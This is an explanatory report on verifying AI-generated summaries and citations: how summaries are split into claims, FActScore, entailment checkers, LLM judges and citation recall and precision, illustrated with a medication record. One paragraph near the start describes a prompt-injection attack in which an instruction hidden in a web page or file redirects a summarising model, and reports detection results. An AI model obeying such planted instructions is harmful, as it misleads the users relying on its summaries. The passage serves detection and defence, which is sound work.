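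Whether the model used the cited passage also matters when a citation is supposed to explain a decision. If an official rejects an application on the basis of a summary, and the letter cites a paragraph that the model found after writing the summary, that paragraph may have played no part in the recommendation. It may still be a valid justification, but if it played no part, an applicant who successfully disputes it will not have addressed the actual reason for the recommendation.

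Security is the clearest reason for measuring influence. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or uploaded file so that the model follows it while summarising, and no reader would think to look for support for the result. In small tests with Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. It was less reliable when the attack changed the answer only slightly, such as when a hidden line made the model describe a pool player as a specialist in the wrong version of the game.

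## Splitting a summary into claims that can be checked

The one-sentence apixaban summary contains a correct statement (the patient has had bleeding) and a dangerous one (the patient takes 5 mg twice daily). A checker that returns "unsupported" for the whole sentence is right, but the doctor still has to work out which part to look up. The problem is worse for a two-page discharge summary, which would get the same verdict whether it had one wrong dose or a full page of invented content.

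In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators break ChatGPT's biographies of real people into separate facts and compare each fact with Wikipedia. Sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them combined supported facts with unsupported ones.

A checker can also accept a sentence when the evidence supports only part of it. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system tended to do this when a statement with several parts was not split.

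### Selecting, splitting and rewriting

The usual remedy is to break the text into claims before checking it. Most systems have a language model do this, in three steps:

1. Select the statements that need support, leaving out headings and remarks about the document itself.
2. Split each statement into claims that a checker can accept or reject separately.
3. Rewrite each claim so that someone who sees nothing else can tell who and what it is about, and when.

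Claims dropped during splitting are never checked. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), the relevance filter in an earlier system, SAFE, removed statements it should have kept. Medical plans are a difficult case. The rules for splitting clinical summaries in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) skip a plan only if it has no clinical content, so they drop "continue as before" but keep "restart apixaban in two weeks".

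The same rules preserve negation and doubt when the model splits a sentence. "No evidence of pneumonia" is a claim about what the clinicians found, and "possible pneumonia" must stay "possible". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier in the original to appear in at least one claim, and the claims must add nothing. Ordinary software can enforce part of this by comparing the numbers and dates in a sentence with those in its claims.

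When a summary contains lists, the splitter can make a different error by pairing items that don't belong together. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The splitter produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

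Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone usually means replacing "he" or "it" with a name. *FaithLens* (2025) specifies the smallest edit that achieves this, and no edit if the claim already stands alone. For medical notes, *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) also requires a date on every claim, and converts "yesterday" into a calendar date by counting back from the date of the note.

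A model that splits a summary into claims may also correct them. If a summary gives the dose of apixaban as 50 mg, the model might write 5 mg, drawing on its training data, and the checker would then pass a claim that the summary didn't make. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the model to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong. The model can also change a claim's date. "Takes" in the apixaban summary refers to the day the system wrote the summary. If the model uses the date of the cited note instead, it will produce "on 2 March, the patient was taking apixaban 5 mg twice daily", which is true but isn't what the summary said.

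Models follow such rules well on ordinary prose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found that one misstated the original text and another 13 (3.2%) made sense only in context.

### Three ways to split the apixaban summary

Suppose the system wrote the summary on 25 March. The table shows three ways to split it, with verdicts from a checker that accepts a claim if any one of the three notes supports it:

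| Split | Claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation and has had bleeding. | 0 of 1 |
| Good | On 25 March, the patient was taking apixaban 5 mg twice daily. (Unsupported) <br> The patient's apixaban was for atrial fibrillation. <br> The patient has had bleeding. | 2 of 3 |
| Too fine | The drug is apixaban. <br> The dose is 5 mg. <br> The frequency is twice daily. <br> The reason is atrial fibrillation. <br> The patient has had bleeding. | 5 of 5 |

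The good split keeps the drug, dose, frequency and date together, because a doctor would act on them together. The date also makes it easier to see that Note A is too old to support the claim. The finest split makes the error undetectable, because each fragment matches something in the notes and none states that the patient is taking the drug now.

### FActScore and its denominator

Min and colleagues turned claim-by-claim checking into a score, which later systems have widely copied. For a text *y*:

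FActScore(*y*) = number of supported claims in *y* ÷ number of all claims in *y*

A model's score is the average over its texts, excluding prompts it declined to answer. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% on biographies, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

The same apixaban summary scores 0%, 67% or 100%, depending on how it is split. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues found this problem on a large scale in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024). They ran several splitters on the same biographies, which 12 models had written about 500 people. One splitter produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and another produced 42.3. The FActScores also changed with the splitter. A vendor's figure of "97% of claims supported" is therefore comparable with another vendor's only if both used the same splitter.

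The formula also rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates. Whether a source supports a claim must be beyond debate, every claim must matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to this. The apixaban record breaks all three assumptions, since readers can disagree about what "takes" implies, the current dose matters more than the reason for it, and Note C overrides Note A. A summary with sixty claims and a score of 95% has three unsupported claims, and a reader needs to see which three. (The score also takes no account of anything the summary leaves out.)

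### Claimify

Some sentences have no single correct split. "Apixaban and metoprolol stopped after bleeding and dizziness" might mean that both symptoms led to both decisions, or that each drug caused one symptom. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a splitter that selects a sentence and then checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. If so, it rewrites the sentence to match that reading and then splits it. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the clear parts.

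That is a sensible way to avoid checking a claim the text didn't make, but it leaves the sentence unchecked. A system for doctors or lawyers should mark these sentences as unchecked, because readers may assume that an unflagged sentence has passed the check.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and another splitter, DnD, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four used the same GPT-4o model from August 2024. The results, in percent, were:

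| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Sentences correctly judged to contain a checkable claim or not | Checkable details covered | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 63.7 | 92.2 | 78.4 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 79.0 | 56.1 | 78.3 |

Claimify also had the best overall accuracy on details, 87.9%, but this measure counts leaving out uncheckable words, such as "iconic" in "the iconic American flag", as correct. In high-stakes work, the share of checkable details covered matters more. Claimify missed about one in eight of these and VeriScore missed nearly half, so those details would never have been checked. DnD missed the fewest, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text.

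### How much context a claim should keep

Human judgments about whether a claim has "enough" context tend to be subjective, so Metropolitansky and Larson used a different test, which produced the last column of the table. They had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. In one of their examples, a podcast guest named John Smith supports government regulations in a discussion of electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find evidence that he opposes regulation of something else, and the checker would then reject a correct sentence.

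Adding context reversed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the version without context did not support the version with it. The four splitters differed by less than three points on this test, so better prompts had not solved the problem. A search limited to one patient's record won't return another patient with the same name, but it can easily return the wrong admission or an old dose.

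Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should have just enough context to identify what it is about. In their example, the name Ann Jansson could refer to more than one athlete, and adding "the Swedish footballer" makes clear which one is meant. If the claim also included her date of birth and club, a source would have to confirm those too, and many good sources won't mention them.

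One experiment tested whether adding context to claims makes checking them more accurate, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% without added context and between 73.4% and 76.2% with three methods of adding it. A separate experiment on ChatGPT answers checked for unnecessary additions that could turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. The more cautious of two rewriting prompts produced such additions in 1.7% of claims, and the other, which had the best accuracy on the biographies, produced them in 9.6%.

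For the apixaban record, the claim "the patient stopped apixaban on 14 March" has enough context. The longer claim "the patient stopped apixaban, which they had started on 3 March for atrial fibrillation, on 14 March" will fail because of the start date, so the check will flag a correct statement about stopping the drug.

### Evidence that splitting may not help

Splitting makes errors easier to locate, but it does not always make a checker more accurate, though many designers have assumed it does. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the effect on a benchmark of ten datasets. With splitting, GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported statements) rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the run rose from $107 to $212. The best of the small checkers the paper introduced fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

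*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) offers an explanation for why splitting text into claims helps some checkers and hurts others. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but each split can lose or distort information, and each claim needs its own search, which can fail. A weak checker gains more from easier claims than it loses to these errors, but a strong one may not. On short statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weaker checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%.

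The effect of splitting also depends on the length of the text. When Hu and colleagues added the preceding sentences to each statement, splitting helped the MiniCheck model, but by at most one point from a base of only 55.5%. They also varied the number of claims for inputs of one to nine sentences. Accuracy peaked when there were no more claims than sentences, so for longer texts most of the benefit came from separating the sentences.

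The gain from splitting also depends on what evidence the checker receives. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the passages relevant to each one. Splitting helped significantly when each claim came with its own passages. It did not help, and often made results worse, when the model received the same block of evidence with every claim. A system that splits a summary but gives the checker the same ten pages for each claim probably gains very little from splitting.

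The medical evidence is mixed. Chung and colleagues asked clinicians to check AI-written hospital summaries against patients' records, sentence by sentence and claim by claim. Clinicians agreed with one another more often on claims (88.5%) than on sentences (84.7%), presumably because a sentence that is half right has no obvious label. Their automated checker, which used a 2024 Llama model, did better on sentences, matching the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of them and 88.8% of claims. This comparison favours sentences, because the checker retrieved up to 50 items from the record each time, and a sentence from the record holds roughly twice as much information as a claim.

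Rewriting claims to stand alone did not help in the *MiniCheck* tests either. GPT-4's score stayed at 75.3%, although the rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the statements, depending on the dataset. That is surprising given what Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They collected statements from 14 datasets, 11 of them from a later version of the same benchmark, showed a language model each statement without its document, and discarded those it classified as ambiguous or unverifiable. This removed about 42% of the statements, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't indicate what "this" refers to.

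The likely explanation, which *MiniCheck* also suggests, is that a checker can often infer what "this" means because the document it receives is on the same subject. That inference is less reliable when the document is a chart with four drugs and three admissions. A search program that has only the words "it was stopped" has even less context, so *MiniCheck* still recommends rewriting claims when a system has to search for its evidence.

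### Sentences or claims

Checking whole sentences is a reasonable default when they are short and each describes one event. The checker should also receive the preceding sentences so that it can resolve pronouns. This takes one check per sentence, and the evidence above suggests that a strong checker will lose little or no accuracy by not splitting them further.

Splitting a sentence is worth the effort when it contains more than two or three facts, when those facts come from different documents, or when an error in a detail such as a dose, date, negation, legal deadline or sum of money could hurt someone. Each claim should then get its own search.

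Checking a summary claim by claim takes more computing and can raise more false alarms. A summary of fifteen sentences with four claims each needs 15 checks by sentence but 60 by claim, plus the work of splitting the sentences. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of supported items, independently of one another, an entirely correct summary has a 26% chance of at least one false flag when checked by sentence and a 70% chance when checked by claim. Missed errors also add up if a system uses the claims to give a verdict on the whole text. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports that, in one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

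When a missed detail could do serious harm, it is safest to check both the whole sentence and its separate claims, and to flag the sentence if either check fails. In the apixaban example, checking the whole sentence can catch an error that checking only the smallest claims would miss, and a good split shows the doctor that the current dose is the part to look up.

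## Deciding whether a source supports a claim

Once a system has a list of claims with their citations, it can check, in order, whether each cited source exists, is about the same subject as the claim, and supports the claim. Each check is harder and takes more computation than the one before, so it makes sense to stop at the first clear failure.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, scored web research reports by 14 models on all three steps. These are four of the results, as percentages of citations:

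| Model | Link works | Source is on the subject | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The gap also widened as the models searched more. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while the other two scores stayed above 92%. Some of these failures may come from the scoring program, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover.

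### Whether the source exists

For a fixed set of sources, such as one patient's notes, looking up the citation label is enough to confirm that the cited source exists. Web addresses are harder to check because a model can invent a plausible one, and real pages disappear.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that ten models fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited, depending on the model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all could search the web. The lowest rate was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search, and the highest was for Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which writes long reports from many searches.

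Their program first requested each address from its server. It counted an address as dead if the server did not respond or returned an error other than 403, a code publishers often use to block automated visitors. It then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classified the address as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as fabricated if the archive had none.

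Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out the 403 responses. But the archive is incomplete, so a real page that went offline before the archive saved it would count as fabricated. The true rates could be somewhat higher or lower.

Separating stale links from fabricated ones is useful because they need different repairs. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research mode were stale, and a system can often replace those with archived copies. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had ever been archived, so a system can only remove the citation and search again.

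The researchers also released their checking program, urlhealth, and let newer models use it while writing. The share of dead addresses in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing rejected addresses. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, usually because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, only 11% were dead, so a system should mark such links "unknown" instead of deleting them.

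A builder can avoid most of this by allowing citations only to pages the system has fetched and stored. The support check needs the stored text anyway.

### Whether the source is on the subject

A source can be on the right subject and still contradict the claim, as the SimpleQA paper does. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum is cited to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

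A source that supports a claim must be on the same subject, so a separate relevance check is not strictly necessary. It can still save money by ruling out off-topic sources early, and it helps with diagnosis. A citation to an off-topic source suggests that the model mixed up its labels, while a relevant source that doesn't support the claim suggests that the claim itself is wrong.

The check can also reject good citations if it reads too little of the source. Onweller and colleagues used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is about two pages of a forty-page contract. If the opening of a long document looks irrelevant, the system should search the rest before it rejects the citation.

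The instructions also need to say that a source is still relevant to a claim it contradicts. When Leung and colleagues had six language models label 624 citations, the models disagreed about relevance on 263 of them, most often because the source was on the right subject but contradicted the claim.

### Word overlap and entailment models

The oldest automatic test of support counts shared words. One version, ROUGE-2 precision, is the fraction of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source. Note C in the example record reads "Apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed." The false claim "Apixaban not stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed" has six word pairs, four of which are in the note, so it scores 67%. The correct claim "The patient no longer takes a blood thinner" has no word pairs in common with the note, so it scores zero.

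Entailment models, the next step, are language models trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early ones were trained mostly on single sentences and performed poorly on whole documents. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022, works around this by comparing each summary sentence with each source sentence and keeping the highest entailment score. The model usually known as TRUE, which Honovich and colleagues released the same year, is much larger, with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and was trained on 1.7 million examples.

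Neither SummaC nor TRUE does well on text from newer language models. *MiniCheck* tested both on LLM-AggreFact, its benchmark of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The better version of SummaC reached a balanced accuracy of 67.9%, and TRUE reached 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Entailment models are still attractive because they cost little to run. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) used small open ones to check RAG output and trace errors to particular chunks of the source text.

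### Small checkers trained on synthetic errors

A checker has to notice every fact in a claim, and it sometimes has to combine several sentences of the source to verify one fact. Existing training data contained few examples of this kind. The MiniCheck team therefore used GPT-4 to make them:

1. Split a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, have GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only when read together.
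3. Have GPT-4 write a document that includes all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. Have it write the document again with one sentence left out. The new document no longer supports the claim, unless the missing fact follows from what remains, which GPT-4 checks.
5. Combine the facts into shorter claims, and pair these with the documents too.

For the claim "The patient stopped apixaban after a bleed", the two sentences might be "The patient's only blood thinner was apixaban" and "The patient stopped the blood thinner after a bleed". Without the first sentence, the document no longer identifies the drug. The versions with and without that sentence are almost identical but have different labels, so a model can't learn to tell them apart by topic.

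A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and a program deletes the sentences in that part one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on the combined set, and it scored 74.7% on the benchmark, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. TRUE's much larger model had nearly fifty times as many training examples but scored almost 14 points lower, so the kind of training example evidently matters a lot.

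Both methods create unsupported claims by removing evidence. Neither is designed to produce a document in which a later passage overrides an earlier one, as Note C does in the apixaban record. MiniCheck also labels both contradicted claims and claims with no evidence "unsupported", so a reader can't tell from the label which problem it found.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training, and its builders can state rules for a particular kind of document. For the apixaban record, the prompt might read:

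> Decide whether the notes support the claim. Use only the notes, not your own knowledge, except for the meaning of standard medical terms. Read the claim as a statement about 25 March. If notes disagree, the later one overrides the earlier one. Check every drug, dose, date and negation separately. First copy the passages relevant to the claim, including any evidence against it. Then answer "supported", "partly supported", "contradicted", "not stated" or "unclear".

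The citation-checking prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a method for training research agents, has several of the same parts. It tells the judge to use no outside knowledge, to split the claim into its important statements, and to give an intermediate score if the sources support only some of them. It also tells the judge to ignore the quality of the writing and any unrelated text in a source. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, but the single source confirms only the launch.

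The rule about later notes is specific to this record. It would be wrong for witness statements, where the most recent one has no special authority. A reviewer can examine the copied passages, and ordinary software can confirm that they appear in the notes.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the passages. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 300 claims. A single reading gave 186 correct verdicts, and a majority vote over five readings with the passages in different orders gave 196. Having the same model play several roles in a hearing gave only 164. The five readings cost five times as much as one for a gain of three percentage points, so they may be worth the money only for a few critical claims.

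In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One called Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, according to *PremiseCheck* (2026). At that price, checking sixty claims against 2,000 tokens of source text each would cost about half a cent. A decision model doesn't explain its answer, so the reader needs another way to find the relevant passage.

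### Classifiers that read a model's hidden states

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates at each layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier to recognise unsupported text from these hidden states.

Most such classifiers read the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so they can't be used with a model that is available only through a company's interface, and they need retraining whenever the writing model changes. They are also inconsistent. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods, eight of which use hidden states, and found that no family of methods was best everywhere. On news summaries, the eight hidden-state methods had an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.59, depending on the model that wrote the summaries. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen faulty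 text a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The Grounding Probe, which Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, introduced in October 2026, instead reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model. It works as follows:

1. The observer reads the sources, the question and the finished answer in one pass. It writes nothing.
2. The program takes the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the observer and averages them over the tokens of the answer. It ignores the tokens of the sources, which are the same whether the answer is faithful or not.
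3. It rescales the averaged list and reduces it to 512 numbers, *x*.
4. It calculates the probability that the answer contains unsupported text as 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on 15,090 answers that people had labelled.

Only the text of the answer matters, so the same probe can check any model's output, including that of a closed one. Rathmayr and colleagues tested it on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset of RAG output:

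| Method | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.661 | 41 ms |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 131 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe (Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.894 | 198 ms |
| Grounding Probe (14B) and LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | at least 198 ms |

LettuceDetect is a small trained checker that marks the unsupported words in an answer. The times for MiniCheck and the prompted judge were measured on other machines, so they allow only a rough comparison.

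The probe did far better than asking the same observer model directly, which suggests that the hidden states contain information the model doesn't use well in its answer. However, the researchers tried only one prompt, and with one observer that prompt did worse than guessing, so a better prompt would probably narrow the gap. The comparison with MiniCheck is also uneven, because the probe and LettuceDetect were trained on other RAGTruth answers labelled by the same rules, and MiniCheck was not.

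The results are weaker for summaries. The probe's AUROC was between 0.770 and 0.838 on RAGTruth's summaries, depending on the observer, and between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries from another dataset. All six models that wrote the RAGTruth answers date from 2023, and no input was longer than 4,096 tokens. The probe could be useful as a fast second check, but it gives one score for the whole text, so a doctor would need a different tool to find the faulty claim.

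### Accuracy and cost

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the scores of the leading checkers on LLM-AggreFact as of November 2026. The benchmark has gained a dataset since the MiniCheck study, so the averages below cover only the ten datasets that both papers used. The last column gives the result on the dataset closest to this report's subject, where each claim is a short summary of a news article. All figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

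| Checker | Type | Average of ten datasets | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (2022) | Entailment model | 61.0 | 54.6 |
| SummaC (2022) | Entailment model | 67.9 | 51.1 |
| MiniCheck (2024) | Small trained checker | 74.7 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4, tested in 2024 | LLM judge | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (2026) | Decision model | 77.9 | 67.2 |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | Decision model | 78.4 | 67.6 |
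| GauntletScore (2026) | Combination of three models | 78.7 | 76.5 |

The best single model scored only about three points higher than GPT-4 had more than two years earlier, although language models improved greatly at most other tasks in that time. The benchmark may be part of the reason. On ExpertQA, one of its datasets, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and the six leading models of 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Ambiguous statements like those Seo and colleagues found in such datasets would limit any checker's score.

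MiniCheck did slightly better on the news summaries than the leading decision models, but only 57 of those summaries were unsupported, so a few cases could reverse the order. A few cases could also reverse GauntletScore's lead. Hobbs and Hinson, who own the company that sells GauntletScore, give it a range of 69.8% to 83.0%. They attribute much of its advantage on these summaries to checking one sentence at a time, which any builder can copy.

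Paying more for a judge model brings little improvement. In Leung and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score for deciding whether a source supports a claim, at 0.75, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.72 at about 1/28 of the cost. The difference was within the margin of error, but only about 115 of the 624 claims were supported, so the test could have missed a real difference. *DocScope* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both agreed with human labels about 91% of the time, though GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per question.

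A system can also use faster models first and a slower one only for the remaining claims. In GauntletScore, two decision models check every claim, and a slower general model checks it too unless both classify it as supported with high confidence. These joint high-confidence judgments were right 98.7% of the time, but they settled only a fifth of the claims, so the saving was modest.

A hospital that can't send records to another company may care more about running a checker on its own computers than about two points of accuracy. It should also consider which mistakes the checker makes, because two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can miss very different numbers of errors.

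### Sources longer than the checker can read

MiniCheck reads about 500 tokens of source text at a time, and a patient's record may be hundreds of times longer. The usual solution is to divide the source *d* into chunks *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, score the claim *c* against each one, and keep the highest score:

A(*d*, *c*) = max over *k* of A(*d*ₖ, *c*)

Here A is the checker's score, from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). The formula assumes that a claim needs only one supporting passage, which is reasonable for "the patient had nosebleeds on 9 March". The table shows two claims for which this assumption fails. Each note is one chunk, the scores are invented, and the checker accepts any score above 0.5.

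| Claim | Note A | Note B | Note C | Maximum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient took apixaban for less than two weeks. | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Unsupported |
| The patient takes apixaban 5 mg. | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.93 | Supported |

Both verdicts are wrong. For the first claim, the checker never processes the start date in Note A together with the stop date in Note C. The second claim passes on Note A alone. It scores almost zero against Note C, but the formula does not use that score.

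Godbole and Jia measured the first problem by running a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck on whole documents and then on 500-token chunks. Among claims whose word pairs were spread over more than one chunk, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% changed from unsupported to supported.

The second problem gets worse as the record grows. Adding a document can raise the maximum but never lower it, so one supporting passage outweighs any amount of contrary evidence. Each added chunk is also another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts a claim on 1% of irrelevant chunks, independently of one another, an unsupported claim has a 63% chance of passing in a record of 100 such chunks.

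Overlapping the chunks helps only when the two facts are close together. It is better to search for the passages most relevant to the claim and give them to the checker as one text, with their dates. For a claim about a patient's current treatment or a law now in force, the system should also look for the passage that most strongly contradicts it. If it finds strong evidence on both sides, it can apply a rule about dates or send the claim to a person. This requires a checker that distinguishes "contradicted" from "not stated", such as a three-way entailment model or an LLM judge.

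Many current models could read the whole record at once, but long texts are harder for them too. One of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more. The two figures draw on different datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Even with short sources, checkers can also mistake shared wording for support. Godbole and Jia found that five checkers from 2024 or earlier still relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source. "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is an unsupported claim of this kind.

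### Citation recall and precision

The verdicts on single claims can be combined into scores for a whole summary. The standard definitions come from ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the passages *P*, joined into one text, support the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise.

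**Citation recall** is the average score of the summary's sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ is 1 for all its cited passages taken together, and 0 otherwise.

**Citation precision** is the average score of a summary's citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't support the sentence but the sentence's other citations together do.

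Here is an invented five-sentence summary of the apixaban record:

| Sentence | Supported | Citations | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban started on 2 March for atrial fibrillation [A]. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The dose fell by half after nosebleeds [A, B]. | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Apixaban stopped on 14 March after a gastrointestinal bleed [B, C]. | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Treatment lasted less than two weeks [A, C]. | Yes | 2 | 2 |
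| A cardiology review is due in April [C]. | No | 1 | 0 |

Four of the five sentences are supported, so recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Six of the eight citations count, so precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

The second sentence needs both notes, because Note A gives the original dose and Note B the new one. For the third sentence, Note C is enough and Note B adds nothing, so the citation to Note B doesn't count. The last citation scores 0 because its sentence is unsupported. The fourth sentence also passes when the passages are joined, although it would have failed if we had scored each note separately and taken the maximum.

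The rule does not penalise a spare citation that supports the sentence on its own. Gao and colleagues chose this because readers may want more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice. But a citation that supports only part of a sentence counts as irrelevant if the other citations fully support it, even though a reader might find the extra one useful. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ALCE is too harsh on extra citations and on sentences that need none. Under the paper's revised scoring, the precision of one fine-tuned Llama 3 model rose from 65% to 79%.

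A summary can score high on both measures and still be dangerous. ALCE checks a sentence only against the passages it cites, so "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily [A]" can get a perfect score if passage A supports it, even if another passage contradicts it. Gao and colleagues also point out that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieves and citing it, so ALCE scores the correctness and fluency of answers separately.

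Both measures also depend on the checker behind φ. Gao and colleagues used TRUE and found that its scores correlated strongly with human judgments on their questions, but TRUE did poorly on the broader benchmark above. A builder can keep the definitions and substitute a newer checker, but should then recalculate older scores before comparing them with new ones.

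## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

Every score from an automated checker includes the checker's own mistakes. To measure them, people have to label some of the same text and compare their labels with the checker's verdicts. Google did this for the LLM judges in a public benchmark, FACTS Grounding, and published enough detail to reconstruct where one judge went wrong.

### FACTS Grounding

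FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer a request from a single document without adding anything to it. Each prompt contains a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The second version, released in December (Google DeepMind, 2025), has the same 1,719 prompts as the first but new judges. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), contractors wrote the requests, and the documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The documents average 2,500 tokens and go up to 32,000. The researchers discarded requests that needed expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so the benchmark is easier in this respect than working with real medical charts or legal files.

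Half of the prompts are private. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, holds them and runs the tests, so developers can't train their models on them.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the scoring:

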